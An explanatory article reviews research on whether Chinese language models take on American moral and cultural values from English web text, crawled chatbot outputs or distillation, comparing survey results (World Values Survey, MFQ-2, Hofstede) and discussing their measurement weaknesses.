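# Do Chinese AI models inherit American values from English web text and from the outputs of American models?

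## What is the hypothesis, and what would count as evidence for it?

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. These models learn to write by predicting text. China's central government requires any chatbot open to the public in mainland China to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Yet Chinese models often answer moral questions more as Americans do than as Chinese people do. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the training text is the reason. About half of the text on the web is in English, by the estimates they cite. Some Chinese developers may also train on text that American models wrote. A Chinese model could pick up American values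 from either source without anyone at the company choosing them.

The conflict with the official rule is smaller than it seems. The state's list has twelve values, including prosperity, patriotism, equality and friendship, and a model can endorse all of them and still call divorce acceptable. The narrower question is why a model from Hangzhou or Beijing would give the American answer on questions where ordinary Chinese and American people differ.

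### What a "value" is here, and how surveys measure it

A value here is a stable pattern in a model's answers and advice. If a model consistently tells users that unhappiness is reason enough to leave a marriage, and consistently rates divorce as acceptable in questionnaires, it has a permissive value on divorce. This definition does not imply that the model has inner convictions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, the position a model expresses when a question calls for judgement, such as whether a couple with small children should stay together, rather than recall of a fact, such as how many marriages end in divorce. Because models pick their words partly at random, Bhatia and colleagues collected five answers to each question, had another model sort them into support, neutral and oppose, and averaged the results across 50 questions on a topic.

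To say whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers need answers from people. Two questionnaires supply most of them in this debate.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run seven waves in almost 120 societies since 1981, giving a standard questionnaire to representative national samples. One block of questions lists actions and asks how far each "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The list includes divorce, abortion, casual sex, the death penalty and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese respondents rate divorce as less justifiable than Americans do, so it is a usable test question. One weakness is that researchers compare new models with people's opinions from several years earlier. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still relied on the seventh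 wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, as the most recent.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) asks about principles more than about particular acts. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, built it on moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures construct their different moralities out of a small set of widely shared intuitions. People rate 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), six statements for each of six foundations:

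- care, about sparing others physical and emotional harm;
- equality, about equal treatment and equal outcomes;
- proportionality, about rewards that match merit or effort;
- loyalty, about standing by one's own group;
- authority, about deference to legitimate leaders and to tradition;
- purity, about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reprints a typical care statement: "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." A loyalty statement is that children should learn to be loyal to their country. Averaging the six ratings under each heading gives a person's or a model's profile. An older version of the questionnaire had a single fairness scale, and its results were hard to compare across countries. Atari and colleagues therefore split fairness into equality and proportionality and developed the new version with data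 collected in local languages from 25 populations. Profiles vary between countries, and *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* notes that rich Western nations endorse purity and loyalty least.

### From training text to an answer about divorce

Suppose someone asks a Chinese model whether divorce is justifiable. The answer has a history with at least two stages.

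In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text is about divorce, including advice columns, guides to family courts, forum threads, Chinese novels and newspaper reports. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After enough steps, the model tends to continue a sentence that opens "She had been unhappy for years, so she" in ways that were common in the training text. If most of that text came from places where people leave unhappy marriages without much shame, the model will be more likely to write that she left, even though no one wrote a rule about divorce.

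The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to hold a conversation. It may follow a survey question about divorce with one about abortion instead of answering. Researchers can still test it by comparing the probabilities it gives to different continuations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the base model of Google's Gemma, the base model of Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom of action higher and words about love and friendship lower. Both companies are American, so "American values" can differ from one American model to another.

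Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers. For example, the question "My husband and I have grown apart, should we divorce?" might be paired with an answer that considers the children, money and the possibility of counselling. Preference optimisation often follows. The developer supplies pairs of answers with one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better ones. A separate program, called a reward model, may learn to score the answers. When Bhatia and colleagues took Llama and Qwen base models through both steps, the example answers had the most influence on the models' positions. Preference optimisation with popular datasets then changed little, because the two answers in a pair mostly took the same position and differed in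 style.

Synthetic data is text that a model wrote, and developers can use it at either stage of training. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer might send an American model many thousands of questions and fine-tune a student on the replies. Those questions might include the one about divorce, or they might all be about algebra and programming. Only an experiment can settle whether values pass to the student in the second case. A Chinese company can also distil its own large model into a smaller one, which brings in nothing American that the large model did not already have.

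### Three routes and their rivals

American values could reach the Chinese model's answer on divorce by three routes.

Chinese models could inherit American values from English web text written by people. English-language pages contain a lot of American and British opinion about marriage, and a developer who needs trillions of words will train on much of it.

The crawled-output route also runs through web text, but this text was generated by a model. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted its answers on forums and filled whole sites with its articles, and web crawlers collect these along with other pages. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model on ChatGPT's answers about divorce without knowing it.

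Deliberate distillation is the route that has drawn accusations. The developer queries the American model on purpose, usually to make a cheaper model perform better, and its values are passed on as a side effect. DeepSeek's V3 model has introduced itself as ChatGPT, which would fit either of the last two routes. Those two routes are hard to separate in practice. WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues used as fine-tuning material, is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. A developer who downloads it and trains on it has distilled an American model without querying it.

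Haslett and colleagues point out that distillation doesn't explain where the teacher model's values came from. If ChatGPT got its tolerance of divorce from English web text, and a student model then learned it from ChatGPT's outputs, both routes contributed, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

Three rival explanations do without shared text.

- *A shared training recipe:* developers in both countries train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the stress on avoiding harm could by itself push up a model's care ratings.
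- *Developers' choice:* a company may want Western-sounding answers, or not mind them; *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek may have had international users in mind.
- *Measurement:* the similarity may come from the questionnaire, since models' answers to political questions can shift when researchers reword them or reorder the options, a fragility that Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, count among the difficulties of the field.

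| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written English web text | Base models already give Western answers, more so with more English in pretraining | Base models show no lean, and it appears only in post-training |
| American models' outputs, posted and crawled | Base models lean more the later their web pages date from, and echo the phrasing of assistants | The lean is as strong in base models whose text predates ChatGPT |
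| Deliberate distillation | A student resembles its own teacher more than other American models, and the resemblance grows after post-training | A student resembles all American models equally |
| Shared training recipe | Similarity appears in post-training even without American text, mostly on questions about harm | Similarity is just as strong where harm is not at issue |
| Developers' choice | Similarity holds only where no one trains for difference | Similarity survives a serious effort to train it away |
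| Measurement | Similarity fades when the wording or format changes | The same pattern shows in ratings, essays and advice |

The base model is the obvious place to start testing, though the results will be ambiguous. Christian and colleagues found that leanings from pretraining persisted in the reward models built on base models. But Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the researcher David Rozado found conversational models left-leaning and their base versions comparatively neutral. A neutral-looking base model could mean that post-training supplied the values. It could also mean that the base model already had the lean but barely answered the survey's questions, and post-training made the lean visible. A lean that grows after post-training is weak evidence for distillation, or training on another model's outputs, because similar post-training methods could produce it too. A sharper test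 is whether a model trained on Llama's outputs shares Llama's particular leanings while one trained on Gemma's does not.

We can test whether developers' choices shape a model's values because developers can evidently steer those values. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved models towards a set of twelve Chinese social values, though the models responded differently to the same dilemma in different languages. The legal rule complicates the test because it covers only services for the public in mainland China and exempts research and development that never reaches that public. Someone in California who downloads a Chinese model and surveys it may therefore be testing a version that no one adapted to comply with the rule.

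### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much writing on this subject conflates the claims that Chinese and American models resemble each other, that they resemble Americans, and that shared training data is the reason.

Resemblance between models can be measured without surveying people, and models can resemble each other without resembling any nation. For example, twenty models could all rate divorce at a cautious 6 out of 10 and match neither country's respondents. This is plausible, because Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Sukiennik and colleagues in which models tended to flatten every culture towards a moderate global average.

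Testing whether a model resembles Americans requires comparing its answers with people's, and the result depends on which countries are included. A study with only Chinese and American respondents will label a model "American" even if it is closer still to Swedes. Studies with more countries find a less specifically American match. In the same review, Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models sat near English-speaking and Protestant European countries in general, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu, comparing seven models with people in 64 countries, found the best fit with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland. The match with Chile is hard to explain by English text alone. A model can also be closer to Americans than to Chinese people without being close to either.

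The causal claim is the hardest to test because Chinese and American models share web pages, published methods, benchmarks and perhaps each other's outputs. Separating these influences requires an experiment that changes one thing, rather than a comparison of finished models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained copies of one Llama model to side with opposite groups of Americans on survey questions, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each copy then answered 5,000 questions from ordinary test sets, such as school mathematics, none of which asked for opinions. The researchers used these answers to train small student models from three model families, with each student learning from one teacher. Among each student's answers that matched either group's majority view, they calculated the share that sided with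 the first group, then subtracted one student's share from the other's. They found a consistent gap in every combination they tried, and it must come from the teachers' answers because the two students differed only in their teacher.

That shows what distillation can do in a laboratory. Whether it happened to a given Chinese model depends on that model's training data. Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about this because DeepSeek, like Meta, lets anyone download its models but does not release the training data.

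## Do Chinese and American models answer value surveys alike?

Chinese and American models mostly answer value surveys alike. Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires about morals to ten Chinese and ten American models. The two groups answered much alike, and both groups' answers were closer to those of American people than to those of Chinese people. A smaller study using a different survey found that two DeepSeek models were also closer to Americans. In 2026 *The Economist* placed 25 newer models on a map of the world's values, and most fell beyond almost every country. The three studies measure closeness in different ways, and some of the models' apparent closeness to Americans is a result of how it was measured.

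### Twenty models and two questionnaires

The American half of Haslett and colleagues' sample had three Claude models, three GPTs, two Geminis and two Llamas. The Chinese half had two models each from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi), plus Ernie 4.5, GLM-4-Plus, Yi-34B and Baichuan2. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Each model rated the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and 19 actions from the WVS. Answer scales vary across the 290 questions in the survey's seventh wave, and Chinese answers to some questions are missing. The 19 actions, which include divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, make up the block about what can be justified, which uses a single scale.

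The models saw one item at a time and had to reply with only a number. The researchers ran both surveys in English and in Chinese. They also varied the persona prompt, which assigned a nationality with "You are from China" or "You are from the USA", or was left out. (The WVS version used the word "national", either Chinese or American.) Each model took each survey 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and persona, and the researchers averaged its 20 ratings of each item.

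The human answers came from existing data. Atari and colleagues had collected MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents, and the WVS had answers to the 19 questions from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

### Measuring how alike two sets of answers are

Suppose there were only three WVS questions, and a model and two people answered them like this:

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Death penalty | Average |
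|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Ben's answers are closer to the model's when the differences are added up, with a total of six points against Anna's nine. But Anna ranks the three actions exactly as the model does, with equal steps between them, and is only stricter about each one. Ben rates the death penalty the same as divorce, which the model does not.

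Haslett and colleagues wanted a measure that would pick Anna, because these questionnaires are meant to show what a person puts above what. They used cosine similarity. It treats a set of answers as an arrow in a space with one axis per question, so 36 axes for the MFQ-2 and 19 for the WVS, and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

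The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

This works badly on raw ratings because every rating is a positive number, so all the arrows point into the same corner of the space. The model scores 0.97 with Anna and 0.94 with Ben. The researchers therefore standardised the ratings first. They subtracted each person's or model's own average from each rating, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. After the subtraction, the model's and Anna's answers both become +2, 0 and −2, and Ben's become +1, −2 and +1. This example leaves out the division because it changes an arrow's length but not its direction. For Anna, the top of the fraction is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and the bottom is √8 × √8 = 8, so the similarity is 1. For Ben, the top is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, so the similarity is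 0.

Subtracting the averages makes the formula the ordinary correlation coefficient, so every similarity score in the study is a correlation between one model's ratings and one person's.

The measure ignores how strict or permissive a respondent is overall. In the example, Anna rates divorce three points below the model and still counts as a perfect match. If Chinese models rated all 19 actions two points more permissively than any nation does, the similarity scores would not reflect the difference. A model that "answers like an American" in this study therefore has American priorities, but it may be much stricter or more permissive than Americans overall.

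### All twenty were closer to Americans

For the main test, the researchers left out the nationality prompts. They compared Chinese respondents' answers with the models' answers to the Chinese survey, and American respondents' answers with the models' answers to the English one. They then used a regression to estimate how much the similarity between respondents and models depended on the respondent's nationality, and whether that dependence differed between Chinese and American models.

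On the WVS, the models' answers correlated less strongly with a Chinese respondent's than with an American's, by 0.30 on average. That gap is large, given that the average similarity across all language and persona conditions was 0.43. Very roughly, it means a correlation of 0.58 with an American respondent and 0.28 with a Chinese one. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

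The gap on the MFQ-2 was smaller, about 0.18, and the developer's country made no detectable difference (p > 0.7, so chance alone could easily produce a difference that large). All twenty models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, were closer to the Americans.

The WVS half of the result is based on fewer models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 refused some questions in all 20 runs, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the researchers excluded them from the main WVS analysis. That left eight Chinese and seven American models. Models refused less often when they were asked to answer as someone of a given nationality, and an analysis with these personas, which excluded only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B, gave the same pattern. Still, the exclusions are not random, because a model that won't rate abortion is dropped over exactly the kind of question on which the two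 nations differ.

The small difference between Chinese and American models on the WVS deserves less confidence than its statistics suggest. The regression covered every pairing of a respondent with a model, more than 75,000 in all, and with that many pairs almost any difference is statistically significant. But a claim about Chinese models in general depends on the number of models, and there were only fifteen, several from the same company.

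The MFQ-2 result has an odder problem, which is that the average Chinese respondent also "answers like an American" by this measure. As a check, Haslett and colleagues averaged the Chinese respondents' answers and tested how well that average matched individuals from each country. On the WVS, it matched individual Chinese people better than individual Americans, as one would expect. On the MFQ-2, it matched individual Americans slightly better.

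One possible explanation is that the Chinese respondents disagreed more among themselves, or that many of them rated most statements about equally, so no single profile could correlate strongly with them. A model would then look distant from Chinese people partly because any profile would. This can't fully explain the result, because in a follow-up analysis each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. But the possibility still makes the WVS the better evidence of the two, despite the refusals.

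### The questions behind the gap

To find out which questions were responsible for the gap between the nations, the researchers left out one group of questions, recalculated all the similarities, and checked whether the gap shrank.

Only one MFQ-2 foundation, care, passed this test. Without its six statements, such as "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain", the gap fell by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and models from both countries rated care above every other foundation, while Chinese respondents rated it only average relative to their other ratings. That doesn't necessarily mean they are indifferent to suffering, since someone who gives 4 out of 5 to care and to nearly everything else would also have an average standardised rating for care.

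Translation could explain the difference, though care is one of the safer foundations to compare. Atari and colleagues tested whether people in 19 countries who have the same underlying concern give the statements the same ratings. For care, about 5 percent of the items' baseline ratings differed by country, well under the acceptable limit of 25 percent. Purity failed, at about 40 percent. However, neither China nor the United States was among the 19 countries.

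Leaving out the statements about authority ("I think obedience to parents is an important virtue") or loyalty widened the gap. On those statements the models were relatively closer to the Chinese respondents, though they matched people of both countries rather poorly. The models' moral profile is therefore only partly American, and much of the likeness comes from how far they put care above everything else.

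On the WVS, six questions stood out. The full gap in this analysis was 0.278.

| Question left out | How Chinese respondents differed from Americans | The gap shrank by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Less justifiable | 0.028 |
| Corporal punishment | More justifiable | 0.025 |
| Casual sex | Less justifiable | 0.019 |
| Claiming government benefits without entitlement | More justifiable | 0.018 |
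| Abortion | Less justifiable | 0.008 |
| Divorce | Less justifiable | 0.007 |

The models' answers leaned toward the Americans' on all six. They were more permissive about sex and the family but stricter about hitting people and cheating the state.

No single question accounts for the gap either. Dropping the question on homosexuality, the largest contributor, removes a tenth of it. The method only picks out questions that contribute more than their share. If a lean were spread evenly over all 19 questions, leaving out any one would change nothing, and the table would list no questions.

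Homosexuality was also the only question on which the developer's country made a clear difference. Chinese models rated it slightly more justifiable than American models did. If the combined influence of their training text and their origins put Chinese models midway between American models and Chinese public opinion, they should have rated it less justifiable than American models did.

### A second survey and a different yardstick

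Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested fewer models with a different survey. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They gave DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a 24-question survey from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Hofstede described national cultures by six scores, each running roughly from 0 to 100 (Hofstede, *The 6D model of national culture*). Most of the questions are about work and everyday life, and none is about whether divorce or abortion is acceptable.

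A formula turns the average answers into the six scores. Individualism, for example, depends on four questions about the ideal job, rated from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5. The score goes up when people care more about personal time than about job security, and more about interesting work than about a job their family and friends respect:

$$\text{Individualism} = 35\,(\text{security} - \text{personal time}) + 35\,(\text{respected job} - \text{interesting work}) + \text{constant}$$

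Each one-point difference in a pair adds 35 points, so a slight change in a model's answers can move it a long way.

To get a model's distance from a country, Luther and Brown added up the six differences. Here is the sum for DeepSeek-V3, answering in English with no nationality:

| Dimension | DeepSeek-V3 | United States | Difference | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | 32.5 | 40 | 7.5 | 80 | 47.5 |
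| Individualism | 95.5 | 91 | 4.5 | 20 | 75.5 |
| Masculinity (achievement over quality of life) | 32.5 | 62 | 29.5 | 66 | 33.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (unease with the unknown) | 57.5 | 46 | 11.5 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Long-term orientation | 29 | 26 | 3 | 87 | 58 |
| Indulgence (free enjoyment of life) | 80.5 | 68 | 12.5 | 24 | 56.5 |
| **Total distance** | | | **68.5** | | **298.5** |

For the first four dimensions, the table uses Hofstede's national scores, as AFS-USA lists them for the United States and GVSU for China. For the last two, it uses the values that reproduce Luther and Brown's totals.

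They called a total of 90 or less a strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 a soft one. By that rule, four of the six models aligned strongly with the United States in English: the Chinese company's DeepSeek-V3 (68.5) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (76.25), which were the closest, followed by GPT-5 (76.75) and GPT-4o (86.5). Only two models leaned towards China without a persona, and both came from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 was the only model to align strongly with China, at 89.25, when it answered in Chinese. GPT-4, asked in English, was nearer to China than to the United States (127.75 against 191.75) but aligned with neither.

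This result agrees with Haslett and colleagues about DeepSeek, but the method is weaker. To get the models to answer, Luther and Brown reworded the personal questions to be about "the average person". Hofstede's question about whether you are a happy person became "Is the average person happy?" A model's answer to that is a factual claim about people in general, and it need not reveal any value. Luther and Brown left the ten questions about an ideal job unchanged, so each total mixes preferences with guesses about the public.

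A second weakness is the constant at the end of each formula, which researchers choose themselves. Luther and Brown chose theirs so that the range of scores from their 36 sets of answers, six models in six conditions, was centred on 50. A model's 50 for individualism therefore marks the middle of this group of models, whereas a country's 50 comes from a comparison of countries. A model that scored 50 on all six dimensions would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China, so it would show a soft American alignment just by being average among models. This can't by itself explain DeepSeek-V3's difference of 230 points. But when GPT-4o answered in Chinese, it was about 50 points closer to the United States than to China, the same difference that a completely average set of answers would show.

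The models also did a poor job of imitating the spread of opinion in a country. Luther and Brown tried to produce that spread by running each survey 20 times at a high randomness setting, but DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions, in both languages and under every persona. It probably gave the same whole-number answers to those questions nearly every time.

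### What Chinese prompts and Chinese personas change

In Haslett and colleagues' data, asking in Chinese or telling the model that it is Chinese reduced its American lean only a little. Either ought to have removed the lean if it were just a default. On the WVS, similarity was 0.042 higher when the survey's language matched the respondent's country and 0.038 higher when the persona did. The figures for the MFQ-2 were 0.017 and 0.014. When the developer's country matched the respondent's, similarity was only 0.008 higher on the WVS and 0.004 higher on the MFQ-2.

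Haslett and colleagues call this effect slight, which perhaps understates it. Switching from English to Chinese moves a model closer to Chinese respondents and further from American ones, so the gap between the two narrows by twice the figure, or about 0.08 on the WVS. Changing the persona from American to Chinese as well would bring the total to about 0.16. That is about half of the gap of around 0.30, though the models still leaned towards the Americans.

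On the MFQ-2, models took on their own country's persona more readily, so a Chinese persona had a larger effect on Chinese models than on American ones. On the WVS, its effect was slightly larger on American models.

Luther and Brown's persona prompt told the model that it was "an average person from China answering a survey question", and its effect was stronger, at least in English. Averaging their totals over the six models gives:

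| Condition | Distance to the United States | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no nationality | 109 | 225 |
| Chinese, no nationality | 145 | 191 |
| English, Chinese persona | 173 | 158 |
| Chinese, Chinese persona | 138 | 177 |

In English, the Chinese persona alone tipped the models' average towards China. Combining the persona with the Chinese language moved them back towards the United States, when it should have moved them further towards China.

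The two DeepSeek models were harder to steer toward China than most. Both stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, while GPT-5 was much closer to China (a distance of 164, against 268 from the United States) when asked in English to answer as an average Chinese person. Of all 36 sets of answers, the closest to the United States, at a distance of 63.25, came from DeepSeek-V3 answering in Chinese as an average person from China. It's hard to think of a cultural trait that would produce this result. More likely, distances in this study can shift by some tens of points for reasons unrelated to culture.

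In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 WVS items to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Two models answering in the same language tended to give more similar answers than one model answering in two languages. This is compatible with the small language effects in Haslett and colleagues' study, because the two studies measure different things. A model's answers can change a great deal between English and Chinese without becoming much more like those of Chinese people. Han and Liu also asked a far wider range of questions than the 19 about justifiable acts. Their result fits the finding that the developer's country matters little. It also means that an English-only survey of a Chinese model may not reflect the answers its users get in Chinese.

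### A map with other countries on it

In late June 2026, *The Economist* published a test that compared models with the full range of countries in the WVS, not only China and the United States. The magazine gave the survey to 25 leading models and plotted them on a well-known map of the world's cultures. The map's two axes are based on ten survey questions, according to *ai values*, a software project that plots models in the same way. One axis runs from traditional values, which centre on religion, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival", which emphasises economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which emphasises personal freedom.

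Most of the models landed in the secular, self-expression quarter of the chart, where most Western liberal democracies are. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True that reproduces passages and charts from the article, describes the models as generally more secular and more attached to personal freedom than the countries in that quarter. *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*, a post about the same chart on the blog Condensed concepts, places only a few models close to the English-speaking world and the rest far from almost everyone. The main exception, xAI's Grok, scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country.

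Models this far into the secular, self-expression corner of the map can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people without being close to either. Their secularism isn't especially American, since Americans are religious for a rich nation and China is one of the more secular countries on the map. A Chinese model looks Western because of its position on the self-expression axis.

The developer's country was a poor guide to a model's place on the map. Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, points to two close pairs: OpenAI's GPT-4o sat almost on top of DeepSeek R1, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash at the self-expression extreme. Such pairs are weak evidence that one model learned from the other's outputs. Most of the 25 points are crowded into one quarter of the map, so some will be neighbours by chance, and the positions depend on only ten questions. Models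 from the same company can also be far apart. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lie at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis, much further from each other than R1 is from GPT-4o.

A questionnaire written for people does seem to pick up something about what a model has read. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rated God as extremely important, chose "very proud" when asked about being a British citizen, and gave answers more supportive of law and order than any of the modern models did. Those answers look a lot like the attitudes of the period its text came from.

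The magazine's second test shows that "American values" is a loose term. The magazine gave the models questions in English from a regular poll of American voters and compared their answers with those of people who had voted in 2020. All the models were far closer to Biden voters than to Trump voters. Two of the WVS questions behind Haslett and colleagues' gap, on homosexuality and corporal punishment, also divide American liberals from conservatives, so the models may resemble American liberals more than Americans as a whole. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, was the only one that came out as conservative on social questions and the only one that did not favour affirmative action for women and minorities.

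## Where do Chinese and American models still differ?

Chinese and American models differ most clearly on the politics of China, where Chinese models tend to view the Chinese government more favorably. Researchers have also reported differences in moral and cultural values, but these are smaller and less reliable. Some appear in one Chinese model but not others, and some come from how a model handles a question about itself.

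### Are Chinese models more collectivist?

Many people expect Chinese models to be more collectivist than American ones, meaning that they put the group's interests before the individual's. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported this for an older generation of models in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*. They gave 472 moral dilemmas in Chinese to two Chinese models, ChatGLM2 and Ernie, and two American ones, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Each option stood for one or two principles, so the researchers could rank each model's principles from its choices. Public safety and social order ranked high for Ernie, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini put more weight on respecting individual wishes.

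The researchers also put the dilemmas to 30 Chinese university students. ChatGLM2's ranking of principles was the closest to the students', but GPT-3.5 and Gemini matched the students' choices more often than either Chinese model did. The ranking left out choices that a model called uncertain, which were about 43 percent of ChatGLM2's choices. Haslett and colleagues object that those 30 students are the only people in the comparison.

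Part of the difference may be due to skill. In a simpler test, the researchers asked the models whether words marked negative in a Chinese dictionary of moral terms were moral. GPT-3.5 judged 93 percent of them immoral and Ernie 69 percent. When the researchers asked about the opposite ("not shouting loudly" instead of "shouting loudly"), Ernie's answers were consistent 53 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for GPT-3.5. A model this inconsistent will produce a noisy ranking of principles whatever its culture. GPT-3.5 also had the advantage of having written the dilemmas.

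*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) tested newer models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) with a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each of its 40 items describes a person, such as someone who likes to be in charge, and asks how much the respondent is like that person. DeepSeek rated the items about power and achievement lower than the American models did. After adjusting for DeepSeek's generally lower ratings, its odds of giving these items a higher rating were about eight times lower than the American models' odds. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.1 to nearly 200 times lower.

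DeepSeek rated benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) about the same as the other models did. It also gave similar ratings to tradition, conformity and security, which a collectivist model should rate higher. Segerer had no answers from Chinese people, so the match is with a general description of Chinese culture.

The models' explanations suggest a simpler reason for the low ratings, which is that both models denied having ambitions. DeepSeek wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal goals and no wish to impress anyone. Gemini also denied any such wish, but chose "a little like me" because its developers judge its performance. The two models differed in how far they went along with a question written for people. A company in either country could have trained its chatbot to answer either way.

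### Opinions on public debates

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about public questions instead of the model itself. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, they collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to argue for and against each statement, then say whether they agreed or disagreed with it.

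They scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, wanting to ban unpaid internships counts towards low power distance, on the grounds that such internships treat people unequally. Agreeing that marijuana should be as easy to buy as alcohol counts towards indulgence. The same four models labelled each statement with the dimensions it related to and scored agreement from −2 to +2. Disagreement received the opposite score. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements.

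Negru and colleagues' main result was that the two American models differed from the two Chinese ones in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people, on all six dimensions. But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had responded differently. If the groups gave the same response to 90 statements out of 100 and opposite responses to the other ten, scoring only those ten would make them look like opposites. The result is therefore informative about the direction of the difference but not about its size.

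Averaged over all the statements, the Chinese and American models differ only slightly. When each model answers in its home language, the two Chinese models together score about 2 points higher on power distance than the two American ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, while China's national score is 40 points above the American one. The gap between the two groups of models is no more than about 6 points on any of the six dimensions.

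The scores also group the models in an unexpected way. These are the averages when all four answered in English:

| Dimension | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | GPT-4.1 (US) | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Masculinity | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
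| Long-term orientation | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.61 |

DeepSeek's scores are close to Llama's, and Qwen's are close to GPT's. The six differences add up to 0.75 between DeepSeek and Llama and 0.81 between Qwen and GPT, compared with 2.88 between the two American models and 3.08 between the two Chinese ones. Grouping these four models by how similar their scores are would therefore not separate them by country.

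Negru and colleagues describe Qwen as close to Chinese culture on every dimension and DeepSeek as an outlier. This is right when the four models are compared with each other, but more doubtful when they are compared with the countries. DeepSeek's power distance score in Chinese, −0.43, converts to about 39 out of 100, almost the same as the American score of 40. Qwen's −0.04 converts to 49, which is still closer to 40 than to China's 80. The conversion is rough, because a neutral answer about internships may not correspond to a national score of 50.

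### How the same dimensions can give opposite answers

Luther and Brown used the same six dimensions and found DeepSeek closer to Americans, which seems to contradict Negru and colleagues' claim that models reflect their home countries. The two teams largely agree about DeepSeek, and much of the conflict comes from the choice of models. Luther and Brown did not test Qwen, the model that makes the Chinese pair look Chinese in the debate study.

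The two teams also measured different things. Luther and Brown measured how far each model was from each country, while Negru and colleagues measured which group of models leaned further in a given direction. A group can lean slightly towards China and still be much closer to the United States.

The larger difference is that in Hofstede's survey the model gives ratings about work and everyday life, while for a debate statement it gives a verdict on a law or policy after considering both sides. A person can accept a domineering boss and still want unpaid internships banned. Someone else might oppose the ban because they dislike regulation, not because they respect rank. The two methods may therefore measure different attitudes in a model, even though both use the label "power distance".

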